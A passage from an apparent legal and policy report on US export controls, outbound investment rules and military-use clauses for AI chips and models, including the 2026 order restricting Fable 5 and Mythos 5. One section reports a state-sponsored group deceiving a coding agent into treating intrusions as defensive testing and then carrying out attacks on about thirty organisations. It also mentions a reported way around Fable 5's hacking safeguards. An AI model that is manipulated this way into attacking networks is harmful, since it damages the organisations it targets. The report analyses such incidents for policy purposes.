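Businesses have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster suggests that they focus on the threshold and on how to add up linked sites. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. The firm calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data centre arrangements "contestable", and companies that relied on the 2009 advice could benefit from that argument.

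Early estimates of the rule's cost are large but uncertain. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. AIAIAI.FYI also relays reports that Nvidia told partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. The SemiAnalysis figure covers about two weeks and combines delays with cancellations, so much of the business may return once companies get licences. SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China itself. If that is roughly right, Chinese companies have a substantial supply that a rule on foreign data centres cannot restrict.

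Another criticism concerns who wrote the rule. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Stan's article quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This could matter because sellers have depended on BIS's published answers to make sense of the military clause, and they will want similar answers about linked sites and customers' totals from officials who may not have chosen the rule's wording.

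### Recommender systems as a permitted use

Section 744.24 contains one test of what AI is for. The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose which products, posts or videos to show each person. BIS gives those of online retailers and social media companies as examples. It exempts these systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat".

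The military clauses restrict only the uses they describe, whereas this rule restricts all large-scale computing for a class of customers and then exempts one use. The difference affects who has to produce evidence. Under a military clause, officials have to discover that a laboratory is working on drones. Under this rule, a company that wants the exemption has a reason to show that it is running a recommender, and a data centre can refuse the business if the evidence is poor. A drafter might prefer this approach if a technology's harmless uses are easier to name than its harmful ones, although it also restricts every harmless use that the drafter forgot.

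BIS's examples settle the simplest cases. A Chinese retailer can rent 2,000 H200s to decide which shoes to show its customers. Other cases are less clear:

- A shopping assistant recommends products in conversation, but the language model behind it can also write computer code.
- An advertising system predicts which advert a person will click, and may generate the advert too.
- A video app trains one model to understand videos, then uses it both to recommend them and to make new ones.

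If the exemption covers any model that contributes to recommendations, a company could train a general model and attach it to an online shop, but limiting it to models that do nothing else may soon exclude the best recommenders. Engineers at Meta described a recommender in 2024 with 1.5 trillion parameters and a design much like a language model's, so neither size nor architecture reliably separates the permitted use from the restricted ones.

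Much also depends on the word "commercial." A program that ranks surveillance targets has much in common with one that ranks videos, and a company might sell the surveillance program at a profit. BIS presumably means a system that serves shoppers or app users, but selling a system for profit does not show that it serves them.

The security argument is weaker for social media than for shops. BIS names "weaponized disinformation" among the threats that justify the rule, and a social media company's recommender determines which messages millions of people see. BIS may have judged that rented computing power adds little to that risk, since such companies can already promote what they like. It may also have wanted to spare large and plainly civilian businesses. These would be sensible reasons, but they do not show that recommending content is harmless.

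### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre can apply the threshold by counting the chips it assigns to a customer and finding out who owns the customer, but to apply the exemption it has to know what the chips are computing. It cannot tell this from the electricity bill, just as no one could tell from the meters on McDonnell Douglas's machine tools what the tools had made.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers already collect usage data for billing and operations, and could use it to help verify what large customers are doing without reading their data. Traditional recommender systems leave a fairly distinctive pattern because they store enormous tables with an entry for each user or product and spend much of their time fetching entries from memory, whereas training a language model consists mainly of multiplying large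 grids of numbers. A provider could compare the two patterns without seeing the customer's code. The comparison is less useful for newer recommenders built like language models, and a customer could obscure the pattern by mixing permitted and restricted work.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a more demanding method for checking large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training, and they would repeat parts of it to see whether it produced those weights. For a recommender system, the record should contain many clicks and purchases, which an inspector could recognise more easily than a military purpose. But the method would require changes to how the chips operate and would expose valuable code and personal data. A Chinese company might be unwilling, or legally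 unable, to show that code and data to an inspector working for the United States.

Some of the technical groundwork exists. Nvidia's H100 and later chips can produce a signed record of their internal software and security settings, which lets a remote customer check that they are genuine and properly configured. Engineers could extend this to show that a chip had loaded an approved program. Someone would still have to inspect the program to decide whether it was a commercial recommender, and repeat the work whenever the company changed it, which large internet companies do constantly.

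Checks on location are further along. A chip can exchange signals with servers in known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because signals cannot travel faster than light. Nvidia has developed optional software that uses this method. It could help find chips smuggled into China, but it is little help with section 744.24, because a chip in Malaysia can serve a Chinese customer remotely while its owner reports its location truthfully.

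An inspector also could not easily spot an undeclared customer from outside the building. At about 700 watts each, 758 H200s draw roughly half a megawatt, a small fraction of what a large data centre uses. The inspector would need the operator's records of who rented which chips, and an operator that had broken the rule would have good reason to falsify them.

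## Can a military end-use clause govern access to an AI model?

A Chinese company does not need to rent American chips if it can use an American model over the internet. The model can run on chips in Virginia, which nobody has to export, so section 744.24 does not apply. The US government had tried to control this kind of access in June 2026, five months before it issued that section. Its order, sent in a letter to a single company, was based partly on the military-intelligence clause, section 744.22. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on it.

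### From the letter to the withdrawal

On 9 June the American AI company Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against misuse for hacking. Three days later it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the company now needed a licence to give foreign nationals anywhere access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

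The order covered deemed exports as well as ordinary ones. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which US law treats as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in Toronto and to one in Chicago who was not a permanent US resident. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff.

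Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the annex at any time. BIS usually lists the parties that a company may not freely supply, but for four days the annex listed the only organisations that Anthropic could supply without a licence.

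On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In explaining the decision, he referred to a BIS evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to measures including proactively detecting and addressing security problems.

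### A narrow clause and a worldwide ban

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 744.22(b), allows BIS to issue an is-informed letter if it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence use or user in a covered country, such as China or Russia. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

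The end-user part of the clause fits the government's concern fairly well. Russia's GRU, which the section names, would presumably want a model that is good at finding software flaws. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the concern a factual basis.

The part about uses fits less well, because it covers only work on military goods meant to support a military-intelligence organisation. A GRU officer who used Fable 5 to look for flaws in a hospital's network would be a forbidden user, but the clause might not cover what he was doing. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not specify which uses he had in mind.

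The order's geographical scope is much harder to explain, because the clause applies to a limited set of countries while the order applied to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown calls that scope unprecedented. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies, but those letters concerned dealings with specific counterparties.

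Nationality was a poor proxy for the risk that the clause describes, because a customer in Ottawa is not obviously more likely than one in Ohio to pass a model's answers to the GRU. Anthropic also could not readily check its customers' nationality. Commerce could argue that a hostile intelligence service can open an account through a front company in any country, but such a service could also work through an American citizen, and the order did not restrict Americans.

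The provision on emerging technology suits a worldwide ban better, since it does not depend on a military use or a particular country. An expert cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published in Dawn, said Commerce had never used it before. Lutnick may have relied on the military end-use clause to act quickly and state a danger, and on the emerging technology provision to justify the order's breadth. If so, the episode is weak evidence that a military end-use clause could support a worldwide ban by itself.

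### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, but he gave no supporting facts. The government had reportedly learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic had refused, and the export control was a last resort.

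Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the results it had seen were minor and that other public models could match them. It had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly asked the government to lift the restrictions.

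Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these accounts is right, because Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings. Some observers suspected retaliation, since Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Even if the danger was as serious as Sacks said, it came from hackers in general. A criminal gang could misuse the model in the same way as a military-intelligence service, but the clause does not cover criminal gangs.

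Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what facts supported the finding of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, and whether other models had the same capability, including open-weight models that remained in public use. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the law on emerging technology.

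At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for a letter that creates a licence requirement. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and that a Commerce Department centre for AI standards makes such assessments.

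Kessler also linked the episode to an executive order of 2 June, which had invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that declines the invitation thus has some reason to fear a similar letter. Congress had called for controls on military intelligence to stop Americans from helping foreign services, not to encourage safety reviews.

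### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

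Legion might have struggled to get an answer, because the Changji Esquel decision would have required it to show that Commerce had plainly broken a clear limit in the statute. The clause applies only to listed countries, but that limit is in a regulation, and Lutnick had also cited a statute. A constitutional free-speech argument might have had a better chance.

The order ended before a court could decide these questions. Commerce could issue another at any time on the same legal theory, and a developer would again have to comply at once or risk prosecution.

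### Is a model's answer an export?

An order under section 744.22(b) can apply only when an item subject to the EAR is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so Commerce had to identify both an item and a movement. Rozenshtein considers three possible targets: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Model weights are the easiest case, because sending them to a laboratory in Moscow would almost certainly be an export. But Fable 5's weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled, and ordinary users never received them. A control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people best placed to fix the safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted those employees from the order for Mythos 5. This removed the part of the order with the strongest legal basis but left the doubtful part in force for most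 other users.

A model's answers do cross borders. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. An answer explaining how to build a controlled cyberweapon might qualify, but most answers, such as a translated menu, plainly would not. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers or identify the controlled items those answers might help someone make.

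BIS had long treated access as outside its rules. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown cites, BIS took the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies relied widely on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick sent the letter.

Commerce's theory for foreigners inside the United States depended on the word "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer but not the model's weights, source code or design.

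The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. The second model acquires some of the first one's abilities without anyone copying the weights. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, the government could argue that giving access to the model amounts to a slow release of it.

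The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from the object code. But the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, so sharing it does not count as a release just because someone could extract the source. Distillation also requires far more questions than most customers ask, so it might justify a limit on the volume of use, but hardly a ban on asking one question.

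Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to items subject to the EAR (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. It was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. In mid-November, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported only that the bill had passed the House.

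Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks this power now. The bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, told the House that physical export controls do not apply to remote access. A pending bill is only modest evidence that BIS lacks the power, because legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency already has. But BIS's conduct in November also suggests that it lacks the power, since section 744.24 does not treat remote use as an export.

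Even if the bill passed, Commerce would still have to show that a model is an item subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown says the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and almost certainly wasn't meant to cover systems like Fable 5. The firm suggests that BIS could instead publish a technical description of the models it is concerned about, in a control-list category reserved for new items. Developers could then check their own models against the description.

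The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, which is one argument for using sanctions law instead of export controls. But the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", and Legion had argued in its complaint that this protection covered Fable 5. The statute also has no direct equivalent of the letter that BIS can send to one company with immediate effect.

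### Restricting the service

Section 744.6, which Lutnick did not cite, restricts the services that US persons provide, so applying it does not require deciding what counts as an export. An American company that knowingly answers questions for the GRU is performing a service, whether or not it has released or exported anything.

Suppose the Chinese university laboratory from the earlier examples uses an American model over the internet to analyse satellite photographs for the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. If the model's provider knows this, it needs a licence under section 744.6. The provider would not have to cut off users in Canada. It also would not need a licence under this section to serve only the laboratory's hospital work, provided the service did not help the bureau.

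The provider may also be better placed than a machine tool maker to find out how customers use its product. It keeps the model, so it can examine that use and close an account in the middle of a project. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. Reddie (2026) warns in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that controls on use turn private firms into gatekeepers, which must monitor customers and judge their intentions while trying to sell to them.

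In September 2025 Anthropic's monitoring detected an espionage campaign that the company attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how the group persuaded Anthropic's coding agent that the work was defensive security testing, much as Iraq once lied about the purpose of furnaces. The group had the agent carry out most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic discovered the misuse only after the attacks had begun.

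Identifying the group as state-sponsored would not have settled whether the strict American rules applied. Sections 744.22 and 744.6 covered it as a military-intelligence end user if it worked for China's armed forces, but not if it worked for a civilian intelligence agency, even if the attacks were identical.

Section 744.6 also leaves out ordinary armed forces, because BIS never adopted its 2024 proposal to cover support for them. If the laboratory used the model to calibrate drone sensors for the Chinese army, the provider's service would fall outside the section. The main military clause would not apply either if access is not an export. An American provider may therefore need no licence under either section to knowingly help a Chinese drone unit, although it would need one to sell the unit a fast enough workstation.

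### Models that anyone can download

Users of open-weight models do receive the weights, but the EAR may not cover them. Section 734.7 excludes software that is already widely disseminated. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this exclusion as protecting free access to information, a value that the First Amendment also protects. Section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR, so it does not cover excluded weights, even if the GRU downloads them.

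The essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion too, because so many people could use Fable 5. This is hard to reconcile with the stronger argument that letting someone question a model does not release it. If that is right, letting millions of people question the model does not publish it either. A company could make both arguments in the alternative, but the exclusion is a better fit for a model that people can copy than for one they can only use.

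The position is less clear before publication. The weights are still on the developer's own computers, so the exclusion presumably does not yet apply. BIS might try to stop the release with a letter, but that would prevent an American from publishing something, and the developer would have a much stronger free-speech argument than a company that sells access.

The only US control written specifically for model weights was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered certain advanced models whose developers kept the weights private. It excluded open-weight models and those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Reddie attributes the exclusion of open models to a practical problem, since nobody can contain weights after publication.

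This created an odd incentive, because a developer could have avoided the control on a closed model by publishing its weights, much as a maker of weak encryption could have escaped the draft controls of 2006 by adding more cryptography. BIS did not enforce the rule, so the incentive was never effectively tested.

Section 744.6 still has some effect on published models, because it restricts American help to military-intelligence services even when no American product is involved. Someone at the university laboratory can download an American open-weight model without permission. But an American engineer who knowingly adapts it to the Intelligence Bureau's photographs needs a licence, and so does an American cloud company that knowingly runs it for the bureau.

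A court would probably want much clearer language before treating the publication of a powerful model as "support" in itself. A very literal reader might argue that it qualifies, since a developer must realise that some intelligence service may benefit. But that reading would largely defeat the exclusion for published material and make developers responsible for every stranger who downloads a file.

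### Models published in China

If the laboratory uses a model that a Chinese company has published, there may be no American involved. The developer, the laboratory and the Intelligence Bureau are all in China, the model is not an American product, and its weights are public. There is no exporter for section 744.22 to restrict, and section 744.6 applies only if a US person helps.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since repealed, would have applied to some foreign models. According to King & Spalding, it covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment. A Chinese developer that trained on such chips could have been subject to the rule, but only if it kept the weights private.

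China's export rules apply to foreign buyers, so they do not restrict supply to China's own armed forces. A Chinese ban on American military users would do little to stop an American officer from downloading a model file that was already public.

How much this matters depends on how good the published models are. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Lutnick withdrew the order. British and American government evaluators compared its hacking ability with that of leading closed models. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

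The evaluators switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the figures for those models overstate the help an ordinary customer would have received. An intelligence service denied access to Fable 5 that summer would probably have lost some capability, but it could have downloaded a substitute and run it on its own computers, where no provider could monitor how the service used it.

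## How have investment rules, licences and contracts defined military uses of AI?

The United States has few ways to restrict a model that a Chinese company builds and publishes in China, but it can stop Americans from financing the company. Since 2 January 2025, a Treasury rule has banned some American investments in Chinese AI developers and required investors to report others. The ban depends partly on whether a developer's system is for military use. The rule lists examples of military uses of AI, which the military clauses in US export law do not. Some AI developers have also included military clauses in their model licences and government contracts, often only a few words long.

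### The outbound investment rule

The US Treasury set out the rule, 31 CFR Part 850, in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024). It applies when an American buys a stake in certain companies tied to China, Hong Kong or Macau, forms a joint venture with one, or sets up such a business. Buying publicly traded shares is generally exempt. Treasury was worried that American investors bring management advice, contacts and prestige as well as money.

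According to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, allowed if they report it, or outside the rule. They do not apply for a licence, and Treasury does not review deals one by one. If investors misclassify a deal, Treasury can fine them up to twice its value and make them sell the investment.

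The ban covers investment in any company developing an AI system that is "designed to be exclusively used for" a military end use or that the company intends for such a use. The rule's examples are weapons targeting, target identification, combat simulation, control of military vehicles or weapons, military decision-making, weapons design, and the logistics and maintenance of combat systems. The same test applies to government intelligence and mass surveillance. The rule separately bans investment in developers of very large models, whatever their purpose.

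| Test | Banned | Reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Exclusively designed for it, or intended for it by the developer | Designed for it in other cases |
| Other uses | None | Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots |
| Operations used in training | More than 10^25, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10^23 |

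These examples fill a gap in section 744.21, which leaves it unclear whether commanding troops from a laptop is a military end use. Under the investment rule, a program that helped a commander decide where to send troops would clearly qualify as military decision-making. But the rule has no general definition of "military end use", so an investor has to compare any unlisted use, such as recruitment or medical care for soldiers, with the examples.

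### Exclusive design and intent

A test of whether a model was designed exclusively for military use would rarely cover a general-purpose model, because its developer can nearly always point to a civilian use. The test of intent covers more. Suppose the Chinese university laboratory from the earlier examples sets up a company to sell an image-analysis model to hospitals and farms. If the company also intends to sell the model to a drone unit for identifying targets, an American fund is barred from investing, even if hospitals would provide most of the revenue. If the company has no such plan, the ban does not apply merely because an army might one day use the model.

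In response to comments on its draft investment rules, the US Treasury said it aimed to cover AI that might threaten national security "without broadly capturing" investments in developers of purely consumer or civilian systems. It still kept a broad definition of an AI system, although one commenter wanted to exclude medical AI and others wanted to exclude products that merely incorporate someone else's model. Treasury replied that a company using another developer's model is covered only if it does development work of its own, such as substantially modifying the model. Removing a model's safeguards counts as development. Fine-tuning a model strictly for a company's internal, non-commercial use generally does not, unless the purpose is military.

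Treasury also judges the use of each version of a system separately, because a later version may have a different purpose. If the laboratory's company adapts its hospital model to identify tanks, the adapted version is a military system and US investors may not invest in the company. The original model does not become military if an army adapts it without the company's involvement.

The reportable category is harder to understand. It includes systems designed for a military use, though not exclusively, whose developer does not intend them to be used that way. For example, a company might buy an old target-recognition program and sell it to mountain rescue teams. Such cases are probably uncommon, and an investor who finds military features in a product will struggle to be sure that the developer has no military plans for it.

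The investment rule is clearer than section 744.21 about whose intention counts, which is normally the Chinese developer's. The US Treasury suggests that investors look for evidence of that intention in their discussions before the deal. A venture capital fund can usually read a company's business plan, question its founders and insist on written promises, whereas a seller of machine tools may see only an order form.

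### What an investor must find out

The investment rule requires more investigation than BIS's customer guidance, which generally lets a seller accept a buyer's account if there are no red flags. An investor is responsible for what it knew and for what it could have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". One commenter wanted the US Treasury to consider only information that investors already had, but Treasury refused because this could encourage "purposeful blindness". The export rules still leave sellers some incentive to avoid finding out more.

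Commenters objected that much of the evidence would be in Chinese or in the developer's files. They asked for a safe harbour, a guarantee that Treasury would not penalise investors who took specified steps. Treasury declined but said it would consider all the circumstances. A written assurance from the developer helps an investor only if there are no warning signs and the investor has made a proper inquiry.

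Once the deal closes, an investor largely has no duty to keep checking whether the company takes on military work. It must report within 30 days, however, if it actually learns of a fact that would have made the original deal banned or reportable. An investor that knew of no military plans may therefore keep its stake in a company that starts working on drone targeting a year later. The rule suits a single payment better than a continuing service, because a service provider can stop when the customer's use changes.

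One commenter asked Treasury to publish a list of covered companies to supplement investors' own inquiries. Treasury refused, leaving each investor to determine whether a company is covered. BIS, by contrast, publishes the Military End-User List. A list would suit the investment rule less well because a company's status depends on what it is developing at the time of the deal, and a start-up can change direction between funding rounds. But without a list, two investors can study the same company and reach different conclusions.

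Treasury uses BIS's lists to decide how strictly to treat companies that are already covered. A deal that would otherwise only have to be reported is banned if the company is on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, or meets BIS's definition of a military-intelligence end user. A company on one of those lists is still outside the rule if it does none of the covered work.

### Counting training operations

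The computing thresholds cover large models whose military purpose an investor cannot establish. A common way to estimate the computation used in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per word fragment × word fragments in the training data

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each word fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. Training therefore took an estimated 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24, operations. An investor in a developer of such a model would have to report the investment, but it would not be banned under the computing test. A training run about three times as large would cross the threshold for a ban.

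Treasury adds together the computation used to train a model's components, so a developer cannot stay below a threshold by training several small models and combining them. When a model is trained on another model's answers, known as distillation, Treasury also counts the computation used to train the original. If the original took 2 × 10^25 operations, the distilled model exceeds the higher threshold however little computation its own training needed. The investor may therefore have to estimate how much computation the original took if its owner keeps that figure secret.

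The effect of the military test is hard to measure. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. That total combines chips with AI and cannot include deals that investors abandoned because they suspected a military purpose.

### A proposed ban on investing in any AI developer

Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act in December 2025. The outbound investment programme had rested on a presidential order under emergency powers, and the act put it into law for seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. The act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered, and Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba to the countries. It also required Treasury to create a way for the public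 to get confidential feedback on proposed investments, according to Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025). An investor unsure about a developer's intentions could then ask the government before investing.

The law firm Covington (2025) reads the act as leaving Treasury free to rewrite the existing rule. On 22 October 2026 Treasury proposed to ban investment in covered companies that develop any AI system. The ban would replace the tests of end use and computing power (WilmerHale, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments*, 2026). Investors would lose the option of simply reporting an AI deal (Stan, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, 2026).

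Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* says that Treasury dropped both tests because the technology is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models. That is a good reason to stop relying on a fixed number of operations, but it does not show that investors were unable to recognise a targeting system. Treasury may have dropped the use test because a ban on every AI developer makes it redundant. The proposed definition would also cover anything that runs on a model, including industrial robots and self-driving cars, so investors could not fund the laboratory's company even if it served only hospitals. In 2024 Treasury had tried to avoid restricting such companies.

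Supporters of investment restrictions argue that money can strengthen a rival's armed forces as effectively as technology exports can. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, quote Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies making this argument. A broad ban also means investors don't have to judge what a Chinese founder intends. But it prevents civilian investment too, and companies that can raise money elsewhere may develop the same systems anyway.

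The proposal would also make it harder for a company to avoid the investment rules by moving its headquarters. According to Rhodium Group, Treasury had struggled to justify its review of an American investment in Manus AI, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. The new definitions would include tests of where a company does most of its business and whether anyone in China can direct its management.

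The public has until 7 December 2026 to comment, and Treasury must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. The existing tests remain in force until then, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*.

### Military clauses in model licences

Developers that publish model weights can attach a licence restricting how people may use them. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, released in 2025, prohibits uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but lists these as examples under a broader ban on activities that risk death or bodily harm. The policy could therefore be read as barring every military use, or as barring only those that carry such a risk, which would allow an army to use Llama for its payroll.

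Some Chinese licences ban military use in plainer terms. DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for its V3 model prohibits "military use in any way", and Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan-Large model rules out use "for military purposes". Neither licence defines "military", and nor do the Chinese commerce ministry's export bans. As written, both clauses apply to the PLA as well as to foreign armed forces, although a Chinese company would be unlikely to sue the PLA.

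Other developers' licences have no military clause. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that does not restrict how people use the software. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 that July under the same licence, adding only a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which also has no military exclusion. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Norinco, a Chinese state arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology, a use that the MIT licence allowed if the vehicle ran R1.

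### Llama and the Chinese military researchers

In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, who had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama to answer questions on military subjects. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, to help gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. The paper did not establish that the armed forces had put it into service.

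Meta replied that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also called the role of one outdated model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. The policy's wording strongly supports Meta's claim of a breach, because a tool for military intelligence and operational decisions is military on any ordinary reading and might contribute to people's deaths. Such a tool would also match the examples in Treasury's investment rule.

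However, the licence gave Meta little practical power. A company can end a user's licence, demand that the user delete the model and sue if it refuses. But Meta could not delete files from the academy's computers, and it had little prospect of making a Chinese military institute obey an American judgment. Meta also seems to have had no way to detect the breach on its own. The researchers revealed it by publishing a paper, much as Chinese military units revealed their demand for Nvidia chips in purchasing notices.

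Days after the report, Meta announced an exception letting American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. The general prohibition stayed in place, so one army could use the model for a purpose, such as analysing intelligence, that was still forbidden to another. A company can make such an exception alone, but two governments writing a common rule would each expect the same exception for themselves.

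### "All lawful uses" and Anthropic's two exclusions

A developer that keeps its model on controlled servers has more power over its customers because it can stop supplying them. In 2026 this power led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the military was using its Claude models on classified networks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts.

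Anthropic was willing to allow most military work, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement in February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described such weapons as ones that select and attack targets with no human involved.

Amodei justified the weapons exclusion by arguing that current AI was not reliable enough and would endanger soldiers and civilians, though he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed for defence. He justified the surveillance exclusion by arguing that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

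The department said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operated without human involvement. It objected to letting a private company decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. A commander who relied on Claude might discover in the middle of an operation that the supplier interpreted the contract differently. The department could add that elected officials and the courts are more accountable to the public than a company's managers.

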